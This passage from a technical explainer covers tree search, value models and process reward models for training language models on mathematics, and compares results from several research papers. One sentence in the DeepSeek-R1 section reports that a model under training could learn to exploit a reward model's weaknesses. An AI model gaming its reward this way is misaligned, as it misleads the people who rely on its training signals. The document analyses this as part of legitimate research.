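Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that passed through step $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the node above. The prior $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the language model gives the step's tokens, so long steps aren't penalised for their length. The first term favours steps that have done well so far, while the second favours steps that the model gives high probability but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ balances the two terms.

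In this example, a node has 9 visits and $c = 1.25$. Child A has an average value of 0.4, a prior of 0.5 and 6 visits. Child B has an average value of 0.1, a prior of 0.6 and 2 visits.

- A scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.67.
- B scores 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/3 = 0.85.

The search goes to B, although A has done better so far. If this visit ends in a wrong answer, B's average falls to −0.27 and its score to 0.33, and the next simulation goes back to A. If it ends in a correct answer, B's score rises to 0.99 and the search visits it again.

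When selection reaches a node with no children, the search expands it by adding possible next steps. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, but a language model can continue a solution in too many ways to try them all. AlphaMath therefore samples up to five next steps from the model, at a temperature high enough to make them differ, and treats them as the available moves.

In evaluation, a new node that finishes the solution gets its reward of +1 or −1. Any other node gets its score from a value model, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. For AlphaMath, Chen and colleagues added one small layer to the language model, next to the layer that predicts the next token, to output this score as a number between −1 and 1. The two layers share almost all of the model's weights, so the value model isn't a separate network. The value model saves time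 because the software can estimate how promising a step is without completing the solution.

During backup, the software then follows the path back to the root, adding one to each step's visit count and updating that step's average with the result.

### From trees to training data

Chen and colleagues built ten trees for each of about 15,000 problems, limiting each tree to a depth of eight steps and running 40 simulations per tree. After a filter removed some faulty solutions, they kept at most four correct and four incorrect ones per problem. A single mistake can ruin a branch. In one tree, the model had the right idea but wrote 7 × 3³ in its code instead of 7² × 3³, and the error carried through every later step on that branch. Another branch took smaller steps and reached the correct answer.

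The value layer starts with random weights and predicts values close to zero, so in the first round almost all the information comes from finished solutions. Backup passes this information to the steps above them in the tree. Once a tree is complete, the average $\hat Q$ of each intermediate step becomes the value model's training target $\tilde V$, so no one has to label the steps.

One loss function trains both parts of the model. For a problem $q$ with a correct solution $x^+$ and an incorrect solution $x^-$, it is

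$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(x^+ \mid q) + \beta \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T(x^+)} \big(V(s_t) - \tilde V(s_t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T(x^-)} \big(V(s_t) - \tilde V(s_t)\big)^2 \right]$$

where $T(x)$ is the number of steps in a solution and $V$ is the value model's prediction. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. The terms in brackets train the value model on correct and incorrect solutions alike, so failures teach the judge but not the writer. The weight $\beta$ is small, though Chen and colleagues give it as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. The newly trained model builds the next round's trees, and they ran three rounds, stopping when the gains had become small. Each round supplied between 57,000 and 59,000 correct solutions.

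### What training gained and what search gained

The main experiments used DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, which had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text but not fine-tuned on worked solutions. With two examples in its prompt, it solved 33.2% of the MATH test problems. After three rounds it solved 53.6% with greedy decoding, which involves no search, so the 20.4-point gain came from training. Accuracy also rose on harder test sets from outside the training data, from 21.9% to 40.5% on Chinese and American examination questions and from 9.2% to 26.1% on university science problems.

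The trained model can also search at test time. There is no answer key then, so the value model has to score finished solutions as well as partial ones. Chen and colleagues tried the full tree search and step-level beam search, a version that takes less compute. The beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples five next steps for each, and retains the ones with the highest predicted values. It doesn't run simulations or pass values back up the tree.

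| Method at test time | Accuracy on MATH | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote over 5 solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Beam search, keeping 1 partial solution | 62.8% | 3.1 |
| Beam search, keeping 3 | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| Full tree search, 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 |

The best method adds 12.7 points to greedy decoding, but a plain majority vote already adds 8.2 without any value model. The full tree search is hard to justify here. It beats the narrowest beam search by 1.2 points, takes more than three times as long, and loses to the wider beam. (The wider beam is faster than the narrow one because its solutions had fewer steps.)

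DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a fine-tuned model of the same size and family as AlphaMath, trained on 776,000 solutions from GPT-4 and people and scored 57.4% on MATH. AlphaMath comes close to that score through training alone, which is impressive for a method that used no worked solutions, but it exceeds it only with search.

AlphaMath's results don't show whether the trees made the training data better. Forty simulations with five children each, over ten trees, produce up to 2,000 steps per problem in every round. The trained model's solutions average about three steps, so this is as much text as about 650 ordinary samples, far more than the 100 per problem in RFT. Chen and colleagues did not train a comparison model on solutions sampled without a tree but with the same compute, so their experiments don't show how much of the 20-point gain came from searching and how much from generating so many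 steps.

The value model also makes confident mistakes. On the test set, the values that the search assigned to incorrect solutions clustered near −1 and +1. The value model wrongly scored the solutions near +1 as correct, and the search will favor them at test time.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

There is a simpler way to score a step, with no tree and no value model. Take the solution up to that step, have a model complete it several times, and count how often the final answer is right:

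$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct completions from step } t}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

These are called Monte Carlo labels because they estimate a probability by random sampling. They can be used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, labels every step in turn. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that Math-Shepherd marks a step as correct if even one completion succeeds. A closely related method, MiPS, uses the fraction of completions that succeed as the label.

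Both labels measure whether this model can still reach the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model solves it only 10% of the time. With eight completions, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a score of zero. A wrong step can also get a positive score if the model recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck. Luo and colleagues, who used eight completions, reduced both kinds of error by leaving out problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

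Labelling every step also takes a lot of computation, since a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ completions from each requires $kM$ completions. Luo and colleagues observed that a process reward model only needs labels up to the first error, and that a binary search can find this error much faster. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples completions from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the first half is presumably sound and the error lies in the second half. If they all fail, the error is probably in the first half. The algorithm then splits that half and repeats.

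If the first error in an eight-step solution is in step 7, the algorithm tests the solution after step 4. Some completions from there succeed, so it tests after step 6. Some still succeed, so it tests after step 7, where none do. These three tests locate the error. With $k$ completions per test and $M$ steps, the number of completions grows with $k \log M$ instead of $kM$.

OmegaPRM also saves all the completions in a tree, so a new search can start from any of them. It gives priority to wrong solutions that began well. A completion $r$ from partial solution $s$ has the priority

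$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-c(s)} \times 0.9^{\,\text{length}(r)/500}$$

plus a bonus for parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited, where $c(s)$ is the success rate from $s$ and the length is in tokens. For a failed completion of 500 tokens, this gives 0.84 if 90% of the completions from the same point succeeded, and 0.48 if only 10% did. The first kind contains a mistake that the model usually avoids, so it makes a more useful example for a judge that has to catch such mistakes. With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many.

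Luo and colleagues report that their method raised the accuracy of a version of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain came from voting over many solutions. The 51% is for a single solution, and the 69.4% is for a vote over 64 in which each solution is weighted by the product of its step scores. An unweighted vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2%, so the process reward model added 2.2 points. On Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, the weighting raised the vote's accuracy from 54.7% to 58.2%.

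OmegaPRM still did better than the alternatives. On Gemini Pro, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels added nothing to the vote, and one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, added 0.4 points. Automatic labels can match human ones for this purpose, though they still depend on gold answers. OmegaPRM trains only the reward model and leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged.

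### Learning from sibling steps

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, 2025) combined tree search with a different kind of judge and also trained the writer. It mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Each step in the trees consists of Python code with the reasoning as a comment. The software runs each new step's code together with the code from all the steps before it, and drops the new step if the code crashes. This removes some bad steps, but code that runs can still compute the wrong thing.

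A step gains a point each time a solution that includes it ends correctly and loses a point each time one doesn't. Its score is the total divided by the number of times the search visited the step. For each problem, Guan and colleagues kept the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

They did not trust these scores enough to use them as exact targets. Even if all 16 of a problem's simulations passed through the same step, an estimated success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. That is good enough to tell a strong step from a hopeless one, but not to rank two decent steps. So they took steps that follow the same partial solution, siblings in the tree, and picked the two with the highest scores and the two with the lowest. The high-scoring ones also had to lead to a correct answer and the low-scoring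 ones to a wrong answer. The judge, which they call a process preference model, learns only that the first kind is better. For a good step $y^+$ and a bad step $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small whenever the good step scores well above the bad one, whatever the two scores are. Because siblings share everything that came before, the difference between them has to come from the step itself or what follows it.

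With this judge guiding the search, the final model solved 89.4% of MATH problems. It solved 88.2% with a judge trained on raw scores instead of pairs, and 82.6% with one that only scored finished solutions and picked the best. On AIME 2024 the three results were 50.0%, 46.7% and 26.7%. Judging steps clearly helped, but the advantage of pairs over raw scores is small, and on AIME it is one problem out of 30. Luo and colleagues found the reverse when they measured how well a judge classified individual steps. Training on success rates gave 70.1% accuracy, and training on pairs gave 64.2%.

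As with AlphaMath, the gain came from both training and search. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 58.8% to 78.4% with a single solution and no search. Searching over eight solutions raised it to 89.4%, and searching over 64 added only another 0.6 points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved none of the 30 problems, while the trained model solved 8 without search and 15 with search over 16 solutions. Much of the improvement came from the judge. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round writer but used the fourth-round judge, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%.

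*rStar-Math* also includes the comparison missing for AlphaMath. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on three sets of solutions, each with two correct solutions per problem from the same third-generation model.

| How the training solutions were chosen | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random correct samples | 72.4% | 10.0% |
| Best of 32 samples, ranked by a judge of finished solutions | 73.4% | 13.3% |
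| Tree search with step scores | 78.4% | 26.7% |

This is the best evidence here that search improves the training data and not just the answers at test time. However, the training sets weren't generated with equal compute. Problems that the tree search failed to solve got 64 further simulations and, if necessary, 128, so the third set probably covers more hard problems than the others.

The method relied on a stronger model at first, so the paper's abstract is too generous in describing it as working "without distillation from superior models". In the first of the four rounds, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model that scored 75.3% on MATH, wrote the solutions. Training on them raised the small model's score from 58.8% to 69.6%, more than half of the total gain from training. In the later rounds, the small model trained on its own solutions and reached 78.4%, surpassing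 the large model, so these rounds did more than copy it. GPT-4 also wrote some of the 747,000 problems, and Guan and colleagues kept each of these only if at least three out of ten GPT-4 solutions agreed. Some wrong answers still got through, and when they checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved at the end, 19 had the wrong reference answer.

### Why DeepSeek gave it up

While developing R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried a similar tree search. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, a value model guided the search for answers, and the researchers trained both models on the results for the next round. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the unsuccessful attempts and gives two reasons. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in a board game, and when the researchers limited how far each node could expand, the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of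 reasoning. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and they found it hard to train one good enough to produce the repeated improvement that had made AlphaGo work.

They also had trouble with process reward models. General reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps, automatic labels were unreliable, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model was useful for ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. The report gives no figures for these results. They warn that their failure doesn't prove the methods can't work, and they accept that search can help at test time if a good value model already exists.

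Solution length probably explains much of the difference from AlphaMath. AlphaMath's solutions average about three steps. A tree with five children per node has 125 paths of that length, and 40 simulations can cover a fair share of them. R1-Zero's solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens. *DeepSearch* (2025), a later method for this kind of model, uses nodes of 256 tokens and a limit of 16,384 tokens per solution, or about 64 steps. A tree of that depth with five children per node would have more than $10^{44}$ paths. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), typical settings for mathematics are still 16 to 128 simulations and a depth of 8 to 20 steps.

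Long reasoning also makes unfinished solutions harder to judge. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a model that rechecks its work may later revise or contradict earlier steps, so the first half of a solution is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right. Monte Carlo labels become less reliable too, because a model that often corrects its own mistakes will often reach the right answer even after a wrong step.

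Such a model needs outside search less because it abandons bad approaches and tries new ones within a single solution. DeepSeek's researchers compared this with voting, where each sample starts from scratch. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one solution.

### Where tree search is still useful

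A newer use of trees is deciding which parts of a solution deserve credit. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same weight, so it penalizes a good opening if the solution later goes wrong. A tree contains many solutions with the same opening, so each segment can be weighted separately. Suppose four of a problem's eight solutions are correct, for an average reward of 0.5, and three of the four solutions that begin with a certain step are correct. That step has a value of 0.75, so its weight is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, even in the one solution that fails. The segment where that solution diverges from the others has a value of 0, so its weight is −0.5.

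*DeepSearch* builds trees during RLVR training, and later methods have adopted its way of valuing nodes. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) also assigns credit by segment. Among correct solutions that branch from the same node, it penalises the longer ones to discourage redundant reasoning. It sometimes restarts a solution from the beginning so that the search doesn't explore only variations of one opening.

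Tree search has not clearly beaten ordinary group sampling, though. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, cite findings that tree-based training performs about as well as GRPO, and they offer an explanation. The selection formula gives a bonus to steps with few visits, but it counts visits to a piece of text, and a language model can word the same idea in many ways. In one of their trees, the search had visited a derivation by substitution eight times and two other branches once each. One of those branches reworded the same derivation and the other used a different method, yet both got the same novelty bonus.

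In the earlier example, if B is only a rewording of A, the eight visits to the pair should count for both. B's score then drops from 0.85 to 0.35 and A's from 0.67 to 0.61, so the search no longer picks B over A. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the problem, that if every inferior option appears in $m$ equivalent wordings, counting the wordings separately eventually makes the loss from exploring them $m$ times as large.

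Their remedy estimates how familiar an idea is from the model's internal representation of the text. Each time the search encounters a representation, the software pairs it with a new random string of +1s and −1s, and a small added layer learns to predict the string. The layer can learn the string exactly after one encounter, but after $n$ encounters its best prediction is the average of $n$ random strings, which has a mean square of about $1/n$. A small output thus indicates a familiar idea, and rewordings share a count because their representations are similar. Changing only the count at test time, with the trained models held fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B. Using the new count in training as well increased the gains over standard tree search to 5.0 and 4.4 points.

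Formal proof is better suited to tree search than ordinary written mathematics is, because a proof checker can reject an invalid step immediately, and rewording the step won't get it accepted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, among the systems that search over reasoning steps.

At test time, search sometimes does worse than sampling more solutions. *Empirical-MCTS* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus without retraining it. On AIME 2025, the model alone scored 56.7%, an earlier tree search called LLaMA-Berry 63.3%, and repeated sampling 70.0%. The paper's own tree search, which writes down lessons from each problem and adds them to later prompts, scored 73.3%, one problem more than repeated sampling. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set, the model alone solved nothing in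 16 runs and repeated sampling solved nothing in four. LLaMA-Berry scored 2.08% and the new method 4.17%, which would correspond to one and two successes in 48 attempts.

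## Choosing the base model

Sampling and tree search can only pick from what the model writes, so their results depend heavily on the starting model. Chen and colleagues ran the AlphaMath procedure on three models. These were DeepSeekMath, the mathematical model in their main experiments; Llama 3, a general-purpose model; and MARIO, a version of DeepSeekMath fine-tuned on 27,000 annotated solutions from GPT-4 and people. MARIO skipped the first of the three training rounds.

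| Base model | Training problems solved, final round | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 95.6% | 33.2% | 53.6% | 20.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 94.5% | 18.7% | 36.8% | 18.1 |
| MARIO, 7B | 94.8% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 2.7 |

All the figures are for MATH, and the test scores after training use greedy decoding. The three models solved nearly the same share of the training problems, yet their test scores after training differed by as much as 22 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the solutions, arguing that a model with more relevant knowledge writes better solutions and so learns more from them.

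They may be right, but they did not score the quality of the solutions, and the results in the table have a simpler explanation. DeepSeekMath was already 14.5 points ahead of Llama 3 before either model trained on its own solutions, which accounts for most of its final 16.8-point lead. The models also differ in size and pre-training, and Llama 3 trained with a much smaller weight on the value model's loss.

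DeepSeekMath and MARIO allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same pre-training. Annotated solutions put MARIO 22.9 points ahead, but its lead shrank to 5.2 points after both models trained on their own solutions. This self-training thus gave DeepSeekMath most of what the annotations had given MARIO, which had less room to improve.

The share of training problems solved also does not separate strong models from weak ones well, because a problem counts as solved if any path in any of its ten trees reaches the gold answer. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its tries has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, and a model that solves it on 50% is practically certain of one. Even in the first round, Llama 3 solved 78.4% of the MATH training problems and DeepSeekMath solved 83.9%, although Llama 3's test accuracy was little more than half of DeepSeekMath's.

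### Separating the solutions from the model

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training Llama 3 on DeepSeekMath's solutions and DeepSeekMath on Llama 3's, then comparing each model with a version trained on its own solutions. The problems, number of solutions per problem and settings would need to stay the same. If solution quality causes the gap, Llama 3 should improve more with DeepSeekMath's solutions than with its own, and DeepSeekMath should do worse with Llama 3's. If the models themselves cause it, each should score about the same after training on either set. The experiment needs both swaps because a model may learn less easily from text unlike its own, as Singh and colleagues suggested.

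AlphaMath's filter could also provide a rough measure of solution quality. It sorts correct solutions into three levels. The top level is for solutions whose final answer matches the output of their own code, and the second is for other solutions whose code runs without errors at every step. Counting how many of each model's solutions reach the top level would show whether DeepSeekMath's were better.

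Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran something close to half of this exchange in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained a weak learner on another model's solutions and varied what those solutions contained.

### Four habits

Gandhi and colleagues began with two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, but the player usually has to try several combinations.

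Qwen and Llama started with similar, low accuracy and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's solutions became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%, a gap that their starting accuracy would not have predicted.

To find out what did, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for four habits in the solutions:

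- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four behaviours far more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times larger, showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked, so size alone is not enough to make a model backtrack often. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful samples, so it cannot reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

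This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues tested it by changing the models' habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen combinations of the habits, then briefly fine-tuned the small models on these solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Llama primed with backtracking improved substantially, matching Qwen's progress. When the priming solutions contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

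Longer solutions alone did not help. In two control conditions, the priming solutions contained either no reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. After this priming, Llama scored only about 30% to 35%, and Qwen stopped using the habits it had started with.

Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with solutions that had the right habits but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as the version primed with correct solutions. This shows that the starting model needs a way of searching for answers more than it needs examples of success. It does not show that a model can learn from wrong answers throughout, because the reinforcement learning still rewarded correct answers.

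This gives some support to the view that solution content matters, though "quality" here means the form of the reasoning and not its correctness. It is weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because Countdown requires very little. Competition mathematics also requires theorems and techniques, and backtracking can't supply a theorem the model has never seen.

### More mathematics before reinforcement learning

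Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach Llama the habits using ordinary mathematical text. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They then made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that mostly lacked them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pre-training on the first set and then reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. The second set brought only limited improvement.

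In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this on a far larger scale and tested the models on mathematics. Without extra training, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy barely rose under RLVR, and on GSM8K it fell. Its outputs typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves up to the 4,096-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily under the same training.

Wang and colleagues then put Llama through mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning, on different collections of text. After training on 20 billion tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages, Llama improved substantially under RLVR. The same amount of training on FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, helped only slightly, and the empty boxes and repetition remained, so mid-training on mathematical text was not enough by itself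 to produce large gains from RLVR.

More mid-training text also helped, but the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. Versions of Llama mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before it, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterward. The style of the text also had an effect that earlier scores didn't predict. In the final recipe, all versions trained on the same 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion more from different mixtures. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on short worked solutions scored 31.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the version trained on long ones scored 25.8%. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions did best and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B.

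Long solutions also caused problems, including sudden drops in accuracy and uncontrolled growth in length. Wang and colleagues made training steadier by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

These results are good evidence that pre-training can determine whether RLVR works, but they don't show how to prepare a weak model without outside help. DeepSeek models wrote much of the long reasoning in the best mixture, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct cleaned up the web text. Some of the added question-and-answer data came from sources built on GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the tests, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that type of problem.

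### When the model also has to judge its own solutions

If there is no answer key, a base model must also be able to tell its good solutions from its bad ones, at least better than chance. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models get when they supply every training signal themselves.

Their main test was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Anna were a knave, Ben would be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Anna is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

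The models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which they needed to act as judges. For each puzzle, a model wrote eight solutions and judged each 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the good solution in a pair more probable relative to the bad one. The training puzzles had two or three people and the test puzzles two to eight. For comparison, they repeated the training with labels from the true answers.

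| Model | Before | With its own labels | With true labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

The last column shows the gain from the model's own labels divided by the gain from true labels. The smallest model could learn from true labels but gained only 0.6 points from its own, and only with the best of four cut-offs for the verdicts. The other three cut-offs lowered its accuracy.

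Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own labels do more good than harm. They inferred this cut-off from a few sizes of Gemma, none of which scored between 7.8% and 31.0%, rather than measuring it directly. Qwen2.5-7B scored within that range and improved slightly, which is consistent with either a gradual rise in benefit or a sharp threshold.

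Low starting accuracy makes the training data worse even if the judge is equally good. In a small sample, Gemma 3 4B accepted 52% of correct solutions and 42% of wrong ones when used as a judge. It was right 62% of the time on puzzles with two or three people, so at those acceptance rates about 67% of its accepted solutions would be correct. The 1B model was right only 21% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. With the same judge, only about 25% of its accepted solutions would be correct, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes.

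The 1B judge was also worse than the 4B judge. It accepted 16 of 50 correct solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The 4B judge accepted 26 correct solutions and 21 wrong ones, and after one round of training it accepted 31 and 9.

Larger models also benefited more from revising their work. Qi and colleagues had each model criticise a solution, rewrite it and learn from the change. This brought the 12B model to 52.8%, nearly the 53.6% it reached with true labels, but left the 1B model at 7.8%. In 100 revisions, the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. In the 1B model, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out.

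More training rounds did not make up for the lack of true labels. The 4B model reached 44.1% after three rounds with its own labels, below the 46.6% it reached after one round with true labels.

The 30% figure probably doesn't apply to other tasks. Gemma 3 4B improved only from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 after training on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge solutions to such problems, but they had no answers to check against, so they could not tell whether the cause was bad judging or a mismatch between the training questions and the test.

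### Memorised benchmarks and random rewards

A high starting score can also mean that the model has seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this by cutting benchmark problems off partway and asking models to continue them. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

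Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pre-training data very probably included problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Its exact completion rate was 20% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025.

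This may explain why Qwen models improved at mathematics under RLVR even when the rewards were random or wrong, as Shao and colleagues reported in 2025. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably on MATH-500, both when a coin flip decided each reward and when solutions were rewarded for matching a wrong majority answer. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

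Qwen's base model was less accurate when the prompt used Qwen's official chat template than when it didn't. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

Random rewards can also strengthen a memorised answer because GRPO limits each update, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. Within these limits, random upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Beyond them, GRPO discards any push further out, so the average push is back towards the old value. A token that started at 0.5 is pushed down if it rises above 0.6 and up if it falls below 0.4. A token that started at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can exceed 1, so the only average push it can get is upward, when it falls below 0.68. Training therefore favours tokens that already had a high probability, which is a form of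 sharpening, and on a memorised problem those tokens lead to the right answer.

Shao and colleagues argued instead that training brings out Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. To test the role of memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily raised Qwen's score, past the best of 16 samples from the model before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

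The evidence favours memorisation but isn't conclusive. The new test removed the leak, but it also changed the type of problem, and because the answers had long decimals, it rewarded close answers instead of requiring an exact match. New competition problems would allow a closer comparison.

The leak may also have inflated rStar-Math's scores on MATH and AIME 2024, since it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its comparison of training sets is more reliable, because every version started from the same model. Leaked competition problems are less likely to explain Qwen's lead on Countdown.

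### Checking a model before training

These findings suggest some checks that need little compute. They are based on how the training works and on separate experiments, not on a test of how well they predict the final gain.

A good first test of a base model is to sample solutions to each of a few hundred training problems, using the prompt, temperature and group size planned for training, and count the problems that the model solves on some tries but not all. Only these problems give GRPO a signal about correctness. Models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in this count. Suppose one model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any try. Both average 30%, but with 16 samples per problem, none of the first model's groups contain both correct and incorrect solutions, while about 99.7% of the second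 model's groups do.

A model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed in every sample. After 16 failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, and after 64 failures, about 5%, so such problems are worth sampling further before dropping them. On tasks with few possible answers, lucky guesses can also produce mixed groups of correct and incorrect answers, so it helps to compare the success rate with that of guessing.

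A base model's score with a single prompt can be a poor guide to its score after training. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with five instructions, and its average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to between 44.0% and 47.6%. The instruction to recall relevant knowledge gave the best score before training but the worst after it, while the instruction to use examples, though the prompt contained none, went from worst to best.

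The next step is to read the model's samples. Checking and backtracking are good signs, especially on problems that need several attempts, while empty answer boxes and endless repetition are bad ones. A short trial run may be more informative than a benchmark score, since Qwen's change on Countdown came within about 30 training steps.

If there will be no answer key during training, it helps to test beforehand, on a small set of problems with known answers, whether the model accepts its correct solutions more often than its wrong ones. Trying several wordings of the instruction is useful because accuracy can depend on them. On 60 Knights and Knaves questions, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B's verdicts ranged from 68% to 90% depending on the wording. He et al. propose another indicator for this kind of training, the Model Collapse Step, which is based on how soon training breaks down.

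Finally, one can check whether the model has memorized the benchmark by giving it the first 60% of each problem and counting how often it completes the rest word for word. If it often does, problems published after the model's release, or newly generated ones, are a better test. A training run with random rewards is also a useful control. If it raises the score about as much as correct rewards do, the gain on that benchmark isn't evidence that the model learned from the answer key.

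## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A model can pass an outcome filter with wrong reasoning if it has memorised the answer or is lucky. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds the area of a circle of radius 2 using the circumference formula, 2πr, instead of πr². Both formulas give 4π, so an outcome filter keeps the solution. Training on this solution makes the model more likely to use the same formula on the next circle, where it will almost certainly give the wrong area.

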